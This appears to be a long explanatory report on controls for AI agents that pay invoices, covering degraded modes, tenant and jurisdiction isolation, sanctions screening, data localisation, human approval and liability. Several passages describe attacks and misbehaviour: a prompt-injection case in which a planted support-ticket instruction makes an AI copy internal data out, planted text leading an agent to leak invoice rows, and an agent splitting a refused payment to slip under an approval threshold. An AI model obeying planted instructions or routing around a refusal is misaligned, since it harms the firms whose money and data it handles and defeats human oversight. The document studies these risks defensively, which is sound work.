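Suppose a day's delay on the €9,200 invoice costs €5 in interest, and a wrong payment would lose the full amount. Paying without the check makes sense only if fewer than about one in 1,800 such payments are wrong. It is hard to be sure the rate is that low, especially as criminals would send more fake invoices during outages if they learned that the platform paid them unchecked.

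A missing check may not justify blocking a payment that meets a margin call. A broker that has lent a firm money against its shares may demand more cash when the price falls, and may sell the shares if the cash doesn't arrive in time. If a forced sale would cost €3,000 and a wrong payment €9,200, paying has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of error is below about 25%. The likely loss from a wrong payment is also smaller than €9,200, because the money goes to the firm's own account with the broker and the firm can usually get an excess back. The firm could therefore allow payments to that one registered account, up to a fixed amount, when a less important check is missing. Keeping some spare cash at the broker would be simpler.

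Payroll also has a deadline, but the firm knows the date and most of the payments well in advance, so it can run the checks three days early and have time to fix a fault. It should also check each salary separately, as Das recommends for payroll files. If three of 200 employees have new bank details and the check on those details is down, the firm can pay the other 197 and hold the three. A timeout after submission is more dangerous here than a missing check, because resubmitting the whole file without the original keys could pay everybody twice.

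An instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, so the invoice platform can take a minute over its checks before sending the order. If a check is still missing, the platform can wait, because the supplier gave the firm days or weeks to pay. The bank has less freedom because it has to act within the ten seconds. Das suggests doing slow checks in advance and repeating only quick local ones at the moment of payment, and insists that a timeout must never become a way to skip the slow ones.

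### Stand-in processing for cards

Card networks have long used stand-in processing for payments that can't wait. If the bank that issued the card doesn't respond in time, the network can decide on the bank's behalf, using limits agreed in advance and information such as a list of stolen cards. The bank receives the details afterwards and normally has to honour what the network approved.

This is a bounded exception to failing closed. When the bank doesn't respond, the network approves only purchases that meet a stricter rule the bank accepted before the outage. The bank can also calculate its maximum possible loss. If it allows two purchases per card of up to €150 each, and shoppers use 2,000 of its cards during an outage, the total can't exceed €600,000, and most of those purchases will be genuine.

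Cards suit this treatment because the amounts are mostly small, a refusal holds up a customer at the till, and chargebacks allow some later correction. These reasons don't apply to a €9,200 bank transfer for an invoice due next week.

The closest equivalent for bank transfers is what Das's proposal calls an envelope. A full check approves a set of payments in advance, such as instant transfers of up to €500 from one account to named suppliers until a certain time. Payments inside the envelope then need only local checks, and any others go back for full checks or to a person. The executor still compares fingerprints and uses each token once. Das estimates that the local checks would add 1 to 10 milliseconds, but this is a target, not a measurement. He is a single inventor with a related patent application, and he reports no trial.

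### Conditions for a safe degraded mode

A degraded mode is a reduced service that keeps some payments going while part of the system is down. Without a planned one, staff under pressure will improvise, perhaps by logging in to the bank and paying from a spreadsheet. Gong and colleagues therefore want the firm to decide before any outage who may approve payments in this mode, what evidence they must keep, and how to add the payments to the normal records afterward. They didn't test a degraded mode.

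For the French firm, a degraded mode for days when the purchase-order system is down could have these conditions:

- It covers only rent, electricity and telephone bills, to accounts that haven't changed for six months.
- It allows up to €2,000 a payment and €6,000 in total, and ends by itself after four hours.
- It uses ordinary transfers, never instant ones.
- An employee switches it on, and the agent has no means of doing so.
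- The payee list, the token, the idempotency key and the emergency stop all work as usual.
- When the missing system returns, the platform runs the skipped check on every payment made without it.

The €6,000 has to be set aside from the €50,000 daily limit in advance. Then, if the system that adds up the day's payments is also down, the executor can spend the €6,000 from its own small ledger without taking the firm over €50,000. For the same reason, the mode can't rely on a limit if nobody can count how much of it has been used.

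The €9,200 invoice is too large for this mode, so the platform holds it. When the purchase-order system comes back, the platform should rerun all the checks on each held proposal before releasing it, because a supplier may have changed its details, an employee may have paid an urgent bill by hand, or a human approval may have expired. If the backlog exceeds the daily limit, the rest has to wait until the next day or go to someone with the authority to raise the limit.

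## Keeping customers and jurisdictions apart

A payment can pass every check described so far and still use the wrong firm's money. Suppose the French firm and a Belgian firm on the same platform both buy filters from the same supplier, and each has a €9,200 order outstanding. If the software attaches the French firm's invoice to the Belgian firm's mandate, the supplier is approved, the order matches and the amount is within the limit, but the Belgian firm pays the French firm's bill.

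Each customer organisation on shared software is called a tenant. Tenant isolation means that one tenant's data, instructions and money cannot reach or affect another's. The platform also has to keep legal regimes apart, because a rule that is right for a French payment may be wrong for an Indian one.

### Where an agent can mix up two customers

| Shared component | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Bank credentials | One login covers every firm's account, so an error in the payer field takes a stranger's money |
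| Database | A query lacks the condition that limits it to the French firm and returns everybody's invoices |
| Retrieval index (a store of documents that software searches for passages to show the model) | A search for "filter contract" returns the Belgian firm's contract, and the agent uses its prices |
| Cache (a temporary copy that saves a second lookup) | The software files a purchase order under "1047", and two firms have an order 1047 |
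| Long-term memory | The agent notes at one firm that a supplier has a new bank account and applies the note at another |
| Logs | The agent reads an error log to find out why a payment failed, and the log contains other firms' invoices |
| Shared tools | A browser is still logged in to the previous firm's bank |

Ordinary software has most of these weaknesses too. An agent makes them worse because its model can use anything in the text it receives. Once the Belgian contract is in that text, nobody can reliably remove its influence, so the software has to filter passages before the model sees them. It should also filter them before ranking the search results. If it takes the five closest passages from all 400 customers and then discards the ones that aren't French, it may have nothing left, and the agent may conclude there is no contract.

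Isolation can also fail without any data leaking. Suppose the executor builds idempotency keys from invoice numbers, and two tenants each receive an invoice numbered 1001. If the platform sends both payments through one account with a payment provider, the provider may treat the second as a repeat of the first and never process it. Adding the tenant's identifier to the key prevents this.

Each firm should approve its own record of a supplier, even if the platform suggests the details. A shared register would let one employee check an electricity company's account for all 50 customers that buy from it, but a fraudster could sign up as a customer, change the company's bank details and redirect the other customers' payments.

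### A deputy with 400 customers

The compiler that overwrote a billing file was a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that someone tricks into using them for the wrong party. Tallam traces the problem to treating the authority to act and the choice of what to act on as the same thing.

On a shared platform, an agent may have access to the records of hundreds of companies. Suppose an employee of a Belgian firm asks a support agent for a French firm's bank statement. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, it will allow the request, so it also needs to check whether the Belgian firm is allowed to see the statement.

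The request can also be hidden in something the agent reads. Willison (2025) describes a proof-of-concept attack by the security company Cato Networks on AI tools from Atlassian, which makes software for support teams. An outsider files a support ticket containing a planted instruction. When an employee asks the AI to deal with the ticket, the AI follows the instruction using the employee's access rights and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

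The defence is to limit the agent on each task to the rights of the customer it is working for. If every link in a chain of delegation must allow an action, an agent handling a French invoice has no rights over Belgian accounts, even if the invoice PDF contains an instruction to use one.

### Taking the customer's identity from the session

This defence works only if the platform knows which customer the agent is working for, and the model must not be the one to decide. Compare two versions of the payment tool:

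```
pay_supplier(tenant="FR-031", supplier="S-114", amount=9200.00)
pay_supplier(supplier="S-114", amount=9200.00)
```

In the first version, the model fills in the tenant number, so a line in a PDF could lead it to enter the Belgian firm's number instead. In the second, the surrounding software fills in the tenant number from the authenticated session, which the login system created before the model read anything.

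An invoice that arrives by email has no login to identify the tenant, the customer firm it belongs to. The platform can give each firm its own mailbox and identify the tenant by the mailbox that received the message, never by the company name on the invoice. An outsider can still send a Belgian firm's bill to a French firm's mailbox, but the bill will not match any of the French firm's orders. The software should attach the tenant's identity when it first queues the invoice and pass it in signed form to each later step, including any work the agent hands to another agent.

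The connection between the agent and its tools is a weak spot. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside data and tools. According to South, its first design had no authentication, and as of October 2025 it still hadn't fully standardised how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it. Developers often built that part themselves, and the easy way is to use one master login for all customers. An attacker could then trick the server into using that login to reach another customer's account. South recommends that tool servers leave permission decisions to a dedicated authorisation server, and that an agent prove whom it is acting for while remaining distinguishable from that person.

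People at the same customer can also have different access rights. If the French firm's director and an intern share a chat channel with the agent, a correct answer to the director's question about salaries also reaches the intern. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people in this way. An external accountant who works for three firms may have valid access to all three, so each session has to be limited to one firm, and switching firms should start a new session with none of the earlier text.

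### Separate storage or a filter

The platform can give every firm its own database, index and bank credentials, or keep everything together and filter by tenant. With separate storage, a faulty query for the French firm can return only that firm's data, because the process that runs it has no access to anything else. The drawback is that someone has to upgrade and back up 400 databases, and an update that misses one can cause trouble, as happened when Knight Capital updated only seven of its eight servers.

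Filters are cheaper but easier to forget. Suppose the platform's code has 300 different queries and each has an independent 0.1% chance of lacking its filter. The chance that at least one lacks it is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Many databases can automatically apply the filter to every query, which removes this risk for ordinary programs. But the database still has to receive the right tenant, and administrators' accounts can often bypass the filter.

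In 2025, tenant isolation failed at Asana, which sells project-management software. In May the company introduced an MCP server that let products such as ChatGPT query customers' data, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. A bug could show one organisation's data to another, and the exposure lasted about a month. SANS NewsBites' *Asana Fixes Vulnerability in MCP Server Feature* (2025) reports that Asana disabled the server from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert Asana MCP Server Data Exposure Incident* (2025). The exposed data included task details, comments and uploaded files.

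SANS NewsBites attributes the leak to a logic flaw, which can occur with either kind of storage, so the case doesn't show which is safer. The flaw was in the new connection for AI tools, so a company that has kept its customers' data separate for years can't assume that a tool it adds for agents will do the same. Asana also relied on its customers to clean up, asking them to delete anything that belonged to another organisation, according to the security company UpGuard. Security Boulevard advised them to check AI-written summaries too, which might repeat another organisation's data.

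A firm that has received another firm's money is less likely to cooperate, so separate bank credentials are worth the trouble even if the platform keeps invoices in a shared database with an automatic filter. Separating the credentials achieves little if the executor can read all 400 sets at once. The executor should have to request one firm's credentials for each payment, and the key store should release them only for the tenant named in the signed authorisation token.

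### Choosing the applicable rules

Jurisdictional isolation means the platform keeps each legal regime's rules as a separate set and applies only the sets that bind a given payment. Six facts mostly determine which sets those are.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Payer | EU sanctions bind a French company wherever it sends money |
| Payee | The payee's country may limit or require reports of incoming money |
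| Legal entity | A group's French parent and Indian subsidiary are one customer but two companies under different laws |
| Licence | A European licence to start payments doesn't let the platform start them from an Indian account |
| Currency | A dollar payment normally passes through a bank in the United States, which applies American sanctions |
| Place of data | Data protection law and storage rules depend on where the servers and support staff are |

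The facts that determine which rules a service applies should come from company registers, contracts and the platform's own records. If they come from the model, an attacker who can change the country on an invoice can also change the rules.

Which rules apply can also depend on the date and the type of institution. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators* (Kawale, 2026) describes a rulebook that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued on 5 November 2026. It applied immediately to large and medium payment operators, but small ones have until April 2028 to comply. Two Indian operators could be under different rules on the same day, so each rule needs a start date and a description of whom it covers.

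### Paying a supplier in India

Suppose the €9,200 invoice comes from a filter maker in Pune, which the French firm has already approved as a supplier.

Sanctions screening comes first. EU sanctions forbid the firm to make money available, directly or indirectly, to people and companies on the EU's lists, or to companies that a listed person owns or controls. The screening software compares the lists with the names of the supplier, its owners and its bank. It has to look for near matches because spellings vary, so it also stops innocent suppliers with similar names. A trained employee then compares details such as registration numbers and addresses. The agent may collect those details but must not clear the match itself. The firm has to repeat the check because a supplier may be added to a list between its approval and its bill. Gong and colleagues include the sanctions result in the pre-payment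 evidence that a firm should preserve.

The French firm's mandate covers ordinary euro transfers, but India is outside that scheme, so the money would have to pass through correspondent banks, which hold accounts with one another for this purpose. The authorisation service therefore refuses the payment, even though the supplier is approved, until the finance director adds this route to the mandate. Without this restriction, an agent that can't use the usual system might try a stablecoin because it works everywhere. Correspondent banking also lacks the European check of the payee's name, so the firm needs to confirm the account in another way.

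The payment message carries the payer's details to India. If the payer is self-employed, the sender needs a legal ground under the GDPR to transfer those details outside the European Economic Area. The ground may be a European Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately, a standard contract with the recipient, or in some cases the payer's own contract, if it requires the transfer. This requirement is rarely an obstacle for an ordinary company invoice.

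The agent may cause more personal data to leave Europe than the payment does. If its model runs on servers outside Europe, the platform sends the whole PDF there, perhaps with employees' names, telephone numbers and signatures. This happens even when the supplier is in Lyon, and the transfer needs its own legal ground. The platform can instead use a model hosted in Europe or remove the personal details before sending the PDF.

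Finally, French companies must keep accounting documents for ten years, and EU banks must keep the payer and payee information from a transfer for five. If the platform deletes the invoice when the customer closes its account, the firm needs its own copy.

### Data that has to stay in India

Some countries require companies to keep certain data inside their borders, a practice called data localisation. In India, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), a circular from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), requires payment system providers to store all data about the payment systems they operate only in India, so that the RBI has "unfettered supervisory access" to it. Providers may also keep a copy abroad of data about the foreign part of a cross-border payment.

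According to the RBI's FAQ, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, as of August 2026 the rule covered banks operating in India and the outside companies that authorised providers hire. The data it covers includes names, account details, passwords, amounts and timestamps. A provider may process a payment abroad, but it must delete the data held there within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever comes first.

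The French firm's payment to Pune is cross-border, so the rule doesn't stop the firm and its bank from keeping their records in France. But suppose the firm has an Indian subsidiary that pays its landlord in rupees, and an Indian bank has engaged the platform to run the agent. That payment is domestic, so its data may be stored only in India. If the platform processes the data in Paris, it must delete its copies there within a day, including those in the agent's memory, the error logs and any text the model's provider keeps. Running a separate copy of the platform in India would be much easier than finding all those copies every day.

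### When the jurisdiction is unclear

Suppose an invoice shows an address in Dubai, a Lithuanian account number and goods shipped from Turkey. The first two letters of the account number identify the country of the account, which may not be where the supplier is established. The agent can suggest the supplier's country and where to look it up, but the service should hold the payment until someone has confirmed the country in a company register.

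The platform could also test the payment under all three countries' rules and release it only if every set allows it. That is a reasonable way of deciding whether to allow the payment, but it doesn't determine where the platform should file a report or how long it should keep the record.

Applying the strictest rule has the same weakness, because it fails when one rule requires what another forbids. It does work for rules that only restrict. If one country caps a payment at €10,000 and another at €5,000, staying under €5,000 satisfies both. But suppose the platform's French licence obliges it to keep a record of every payment it processes for five years. For the subsidiary's rent, the Indian rule requires it to delete the foreign copy within a day. Either rule could be called the stricter one, and no retention period in Paris satisfies both.

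The platform may avoid this conflict by storing the record in India and opening it from France when needed, which the RBI allows for customer disputes. But if a French regulator asks for the data, the platform needs the RBI's approval before providing it. A lawyer would need to determine whether access to a record in India satisfies the French duty.

Sanctions can produce a sharper conflict. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on Cuba. Suppose the French firm owes €9,200 to a Cuban supplier that isn't on any European list. A platform that screens every customer against every country's lists as a precaution would refuse the payment and might put the firm in breach of EU law. In a 2021 case involving an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason. But if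 the evidence suggests that the company did so to comply with the American rules, it has to prove otherwise. A reason code such as `US_CUBA_SANCTIONS` in the platform's records would be strong evidence that the firm was complying with those rules.

Holding the payment indefinitely has the same effect as refusing it. Lawyers need to settle known conflicts in advance and give the service a specific rule for each, such as which lists apply to which company. The firm can also ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the American rules if not complying would seriously harm its interests. A new conflict should go to a person with the authority to decide which law the firm risks breaking. A model can summarise the two laws for that person but shouldn't make the choice.

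### Project Mandala

Bank staff still do much of the work of finding and applying cross-border rules by hand. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, worked with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore to test a way to automate this work. BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024) describes the effort, called Project Mandala. It was built for banks, but an authorisation service for AI agents also has to find and apply these rules.

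Each bank runs software with a library of machine-readable rules. The sending bank enters the sending country, the receiving country, the type of transaction and the amount. The software selects the matching rules from its own library and requests any it doesn't have from the receiving bank or a central bank. It then makes a checklist and runs the checks before any money moves.

The first test concerned a loan from Singapore to Malaysia. A Malaysian company needs the central bank's approval before its foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit. A company that owes 95 million therefore needs approval to borrow another 8 million. At present, the Malaysian bank may not discover that approval is missing until the money arrives, and then it has to send the money back. Mandala checks the loan against the central bank's records beforehand.

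In the second test, a South Korean company bought unlisted debt from an Australian one and paid partly by cancelling an existing debt. BIS writes the amount transferred as

C = A − B

where A is the value of the purchase and B the part offset against the old debt. Suppose A is $90,000 and B is $30,000, so $60,000 moves, and the company has already bought $20,000 of such debt that year. Korean rules count purchases, so the yearly total is $110,000. That is above the $100,000 threshold, and the company needs a certificate from the central bank. Software that counted only the money sent this time would get $80,000 and miss the requirement. It would also apply the wrong rules if an agent labelled the purchase an invoice payment, so the type of transaction has to come from the contract.

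Both tests included sanctions screening. The sending bank screens its client and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it ran the check correctly, without revealing the client's data. The proof contains a fingerprint of the sanctions list, so the receiving bank can tell which version the sender used. When the list is private to one bank, the two banks run the comparison jointly without showing each other their entries. In a Swift test environment with two simulated banks, the payment message included an identifier that let the receiving bank find the proofs.

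The Mandala tests show that software can select and apply numerical thresholds and list checks across borders. BIS deliberately chose such rules. It excluded judgements that are hard to express as a number or a yes-or-no answer, as well as the report that an Australian bank must file after the transaction. It says that compliance costs could fall, but that this needs more analysis. Gong and colleagues class Mandala as an experiment that provides no evidence of how well such controls work in production.

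BIS also left legal liability out of the project. In its report, BIS asks who would be responsible if the sending bank applied an outdated rule received from another bank, or if the receiving bank relied on a faulty check by the sender. A French firm whose platform obtained Indian rules this way would face the same uncertainty. In November 2025, BIS announced on its *Project Mandala* page a second phase to measure the benefits and try more uses. The central banks of France and India are both partners, although BIS didn't name any test cases in the announcement.

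## When a human must approve

When the authorisation service can't decide whether to allow a payment, for example because two countries' laws conflict, it sends the payment to a person who may approve or refuse it. This is called escalation, and it is one of the outcomes in Singapore's SAFR design. Firms also escalate payments that have passed every check, usually because the amount is large. Reviewing takes staff time, and in experiments people approved many requests they should have refused. A firm therefore has to decide which payments are worth reviewing and make sure reviewers catch the ones that should be refused.

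### Before, during and after the payment

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Effect on a wrong instant transfer of €9,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Approves or refuses while the service holds the proposal | Can prevent the loss |
| Monitoring during | Watches payments go out and can press the emergency stop | Too late for this payment, but can stop the next one |
| Review after | Checks completed payments, often a sample | Can only lead to a recall request |

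An instant transfer settles before an employee can read an alert and act on it, but monitoring is still useful when a fault repeats. If an agent pays a wrong €2,000 bill every minute and an employee stops it after eight minutes, €16,000 is gone, but the remaining €34,000 of the daily limit is safe. Reviewing completed payments is the easiest form of oversight because staff can do it at any time. It also shows how often the agent is wrong, which a firm needs to know before deciding what to escalate.

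IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Its example of a critical step is a payment above a preset amount, which the firm has to choose.

### When a review is worth its cost

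A simple rule is to review a payment when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and c is the cost of a review. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong payment loses the full amount, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and a review costs €4, which is five minutes of work at €48 an hour.

- For the €9,200 invoice, a review saves 0.001 × €9,200 × 0.6 = €5.52 on average. This is more than €4, so the service escalates it.
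- For a €2,000 invoice, it saves €1.20, so the service pays without asking anyone.
- The break-even amount is €4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.6), or about €6,667.

The break-even amount depends heavily on these assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-aid payments, also allows five minutes per review but assumes that staff correct 80% of the errors they look at. At that rate, the break-even amount falls to €5,000.

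The chance of error also differs between payments. If a supplier changed its bank details last week and the chance of fraud is 2%, reviewing its €2,000 invoice saves €24 on average. The service should therefore send payments for human approval based on risk as well as amount.

A firm that wants to skip reviews needs evidence that errors are rare enough. For a €2,000 payment, a review stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.33% of such payments are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests dividing three by this break-even rate to find how many audits, all error-free, would support skipping reviews. That gives about 900 audits for payments of €2,000 and 4,140 for payments of €9,200. The audited payments have to resemble future ones, so a new model or a new type of supplier weakens the evidence.

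Some agents also need checks partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for timing these checks in multi-step tasks. In the study, 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with intermediate checks than with one check at the end. The model is based only on time, so it suits tasks the user can redo, not instant transfers.

### Correlated errors and known thresholds

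The rule treats each payment separately, but errors can come in groups. Suppose 25 invoices for €2,000 each arrive on one day. If their errors are independent, reviewing any one of them saves €1.20. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a faulty model update has made all 25 wrong in the same way. If a reviewer checks one invoice before any payment goes out, and the firm holds the rest if that invoice is wrong, the review saves 0.001 × €50,000 × 0.6 = €30. It therefore makes sense to check one or two payments from each batch, particularly after an update.

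The average loss without review is €50 a day in both cases. With independent errors, the firm will rarely lose more than €2,000 in a day. With the shared fault, it loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and €50,000 on the remaining day. A firm that can't afford to lose €50,000 should therefore review more than it would under the rule, which is based only on average losses.

The reviewer's mistakes may also be correlated with the agent's, since a fake invoice good enough to pass the earlier checks may also convince a person. If this lowers the share caught from 60% to 30%, reviewing the €9,200 invoice saves only €2.76, which is less than the €4 the review costs.

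An attacker who knows the threshold is €6,667 will send a bill for slightly less, such as €6,600. Fake invoices will therefore be more common just below the threshold, and the 0.1% error rate will no longer apply there. If 1% of invoices in that range are fake, reviewing one saves €39.60 on average. Keeping the threshold secret helps only until an employee mentions it or a fraudster works it out from which bills get paid quickly.

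Random reviews are a better defence. If the platform sends a random 10% of smaller payments to a reviewer who catches 60% of fakes, each fake has a 6% chance of being caught. A fraudster who sends ten has about a 46% chance of being caught at least once. The reviews cost an average of €0.40 per smaller payment.

### What makes an approval real

The approver has to see the transaction itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary,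 so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

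Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts brought a further gain, but this could be chance because only 20 people used each screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests and refused about one in seven good ones. If each wrong refusal costs the French firm €10 to sort out, wrong refusals add about €1.40 to the cost of a review, which leaves the €9,200 invoice barely worth reviewing.

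For that invoice, the screen should show the payee, the account number and any recent change to it, the amount, the payment system, how much the firm still owes on the order, and why the service escalated the payment. This information should come from the firm's records. The agent may add an explanation if the screen marks it as unverified. The approval should cover the proposal's fingerprint, as the token does.

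The approver must also be independent of the requester, because the employee who ordered the filters may want a favourite supplier paid. The service should choose the approver, because an agent that could choose might keep asking people until one agreed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An invoice agent might split the refused €9,200 bill into two payments of €4,600, both below the threshold. A refusal should therefore block every new proposal for that invoice until a person reopens it.

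Approvers need time and the power to refuse. A manager with 200 requests to clear in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the firm blames her for every late payment but never for a wrong one, she has good reason to approve everything.

If nobody answers an approval request by the deadline, the service must refuse the payment. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody can reach the human supervisor. Before refusing, the service can ask a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer by the deadline either, the service refuses the payment and tells the supplier's contact at the firm. Somebody can propose the payment again later.

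Approvals should also expire. The director might approve a payment on Monday that is scheduled for Friday, and the supplier might report on Wednesday that a thief has taken over its mailbox. A 24-hour limit would make her decide again before the payment goes out. IMDA describes a coding agent from Tencent whose permission to edit files ends with the session, while its permission to run a given command can be permanent. A permanent approval to pay a supplier amounts to a change in the mandate, so it shouldn't be an option on the approval screen.

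### Dual approval

Under dual approval, two people must approve a payment before the service issues a token. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. At €4 a review, the extra 24 percentage points justify a second reviewer only for payments above about €16,667. The French firm's agent may pay at most €10,000, so catching its mistakes would not alone justify a second approver.

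The main reason for dual approval is to stop one dishonest or deceived employee from releasing money alone. This matters most for changes to a supplier's bank details or to the agent's limits, because one bad change can affect many payments. The two approvers must review the request independently. If the second approver sees that a director has already approved it, he may assume she checked it and approve without looking, leaving only the director's review. The agent's own proposal should never count as one of the approvals.

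### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Expertise reduces it but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and received deliberately wrong AI advice on 12 of 40 cases. Correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that takes one click to approve but a long form to refuse would encourage the same behaviour.

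Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. The largest direct measurement of it is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use it and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

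Anthropic sells the product with that automated check and published the test to explain why the check was becoming the default. The testers also had little to lose because they were working on someone else's code. An accounts clerk might take more care over an invoice. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of command prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

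In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. People without a software background did better in the experiment. Participants in every group felt they had a lot of control.

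The table puts some of these rates into the escalation rule, keeping the 0.1% chance of error and the €4 cost.

| Measured result | Errors caught | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 75.8% | about €5,300 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 59.6% | about €6,700 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | about €8,900 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | about €29,400 |
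| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about €80,000 |

At Anthropic's rates, no payment within the agent's €10,000 cap would be worth reviewing. None of these experiments tested invoice clerks, so a firm can't adopt one of the figures as is. The figures may also overstate how often reviewers catch rare errors. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, as were half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study. If 0.1% of invoices were wrong, a clerk who reviews 50 a day would see a wrong one about once every 20 working days, and people tend to miss things they rarely find.

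The firm can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by mixing fake invoices into the queue and making sure the executor can't pay them. Fakes may be easier to spot than real errors, so the result is probably an upper limit. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse and how quickly they answer. Fast answers are a useful warning, but a low refusal rate is ambiguous because reviewers should refuse almost nothing if the agent is very accurate.

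If the rate is poor, the best remedy is probably to send each reviewer fewer payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes moving people between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. Software can take over much of the routine checking, as Anthropic's result suggests, provided it can only hold payments, not release them. The clerk then has time for checks the software can't do, such as calling the supplier or asking the warehouse what arrived.

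### Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank in Malaysia lets customers move money by typing a request such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" or sending a photo of a bill. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which four agents use the same in-house language model, ILMU, each with a small add-on trained for its task.

1. The Guardrails agent blocks unsafe or forbidden requests.
2. The Intent agent works out whether the customer wants a payment, information about an account or something else.
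3. The Payment agent extracts the recipient, bank, account or telephone number, amount and reference, and asks about anything missing. The FAQ agent handles general questions instead.
4. For a payment, ordinary bank systems check the balance, the limits and the money-laundering rules.
5. The customer sees a summary and must choose Approve, Decline or Edit.

Malaysian regulation requires the customer to act on every transfer. It also requires a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, for a transfer to another person if the payment or the day's total exceeds RM250 (roughly €50). For a payment to a merchant, only the amount of that payment counts.

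The bank had more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month, or fewer than two per user. Approval fatigue should therefore be much less of a problem for its customers than for a programmer who answers dozens of prompts in a session. A customer also usually knows whom she meant to pay. She is less able to judge a payment when the details come from a screenshot, because she may never have checked the account number in it.

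Chua and colleagues report made-up or wrong answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's logs, mostly from the FAQ agent. They say such errors are rare in payments and don't affect execution because of the format checks, the guardrails and the customer's confirmation. The bank tolerates an error rate of up to 0.5% in payments. If all 80,000 monthly transactions were transfers, that could leave up to 400 wrong proposals for the later safeguards to catch.

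The researchers work for Ryt Bank, its technology partner YTL AI Labs and Universiti Malaya, so the people who built the system also tested it. They compared ILMU with four models from OpenAI and Google on 2,000 test conversations, which a language model drafted and experts corrected. The researchers don't report how many customers declined or edited a payment, or how many transfers went to the wrong person. Ryt Bank shows that a licensed bank can run this kind of service at a modest scale, but without those figures outsiders can't tell how many errors the confirmation step catches.

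## What the law and supervisors require

If the agent sends €9,200 to a fraudster's account, the fraudster owes the money back but has usually disappeared, so the customer, the bank or the platform bears the loss. Under most payment laws, which of them bears it depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment in the legal sense. A token from an authorisation service doesn't settle that question. The payment laws described below are binding, but lawmakers wrote them for people and ordinary software, and how they apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions is partly unsettled.

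### Three American answers

Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, applies when an American household's agent pays from a bank account. If a thief uses a consumer's card or password, the rule normally limits the consumer's loss to $50, provided she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it. The limit doesn't cover transfers made by someone she gave the card or password to. If a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave him, for example, the official commentary says she is fully liable for his transfers until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them.

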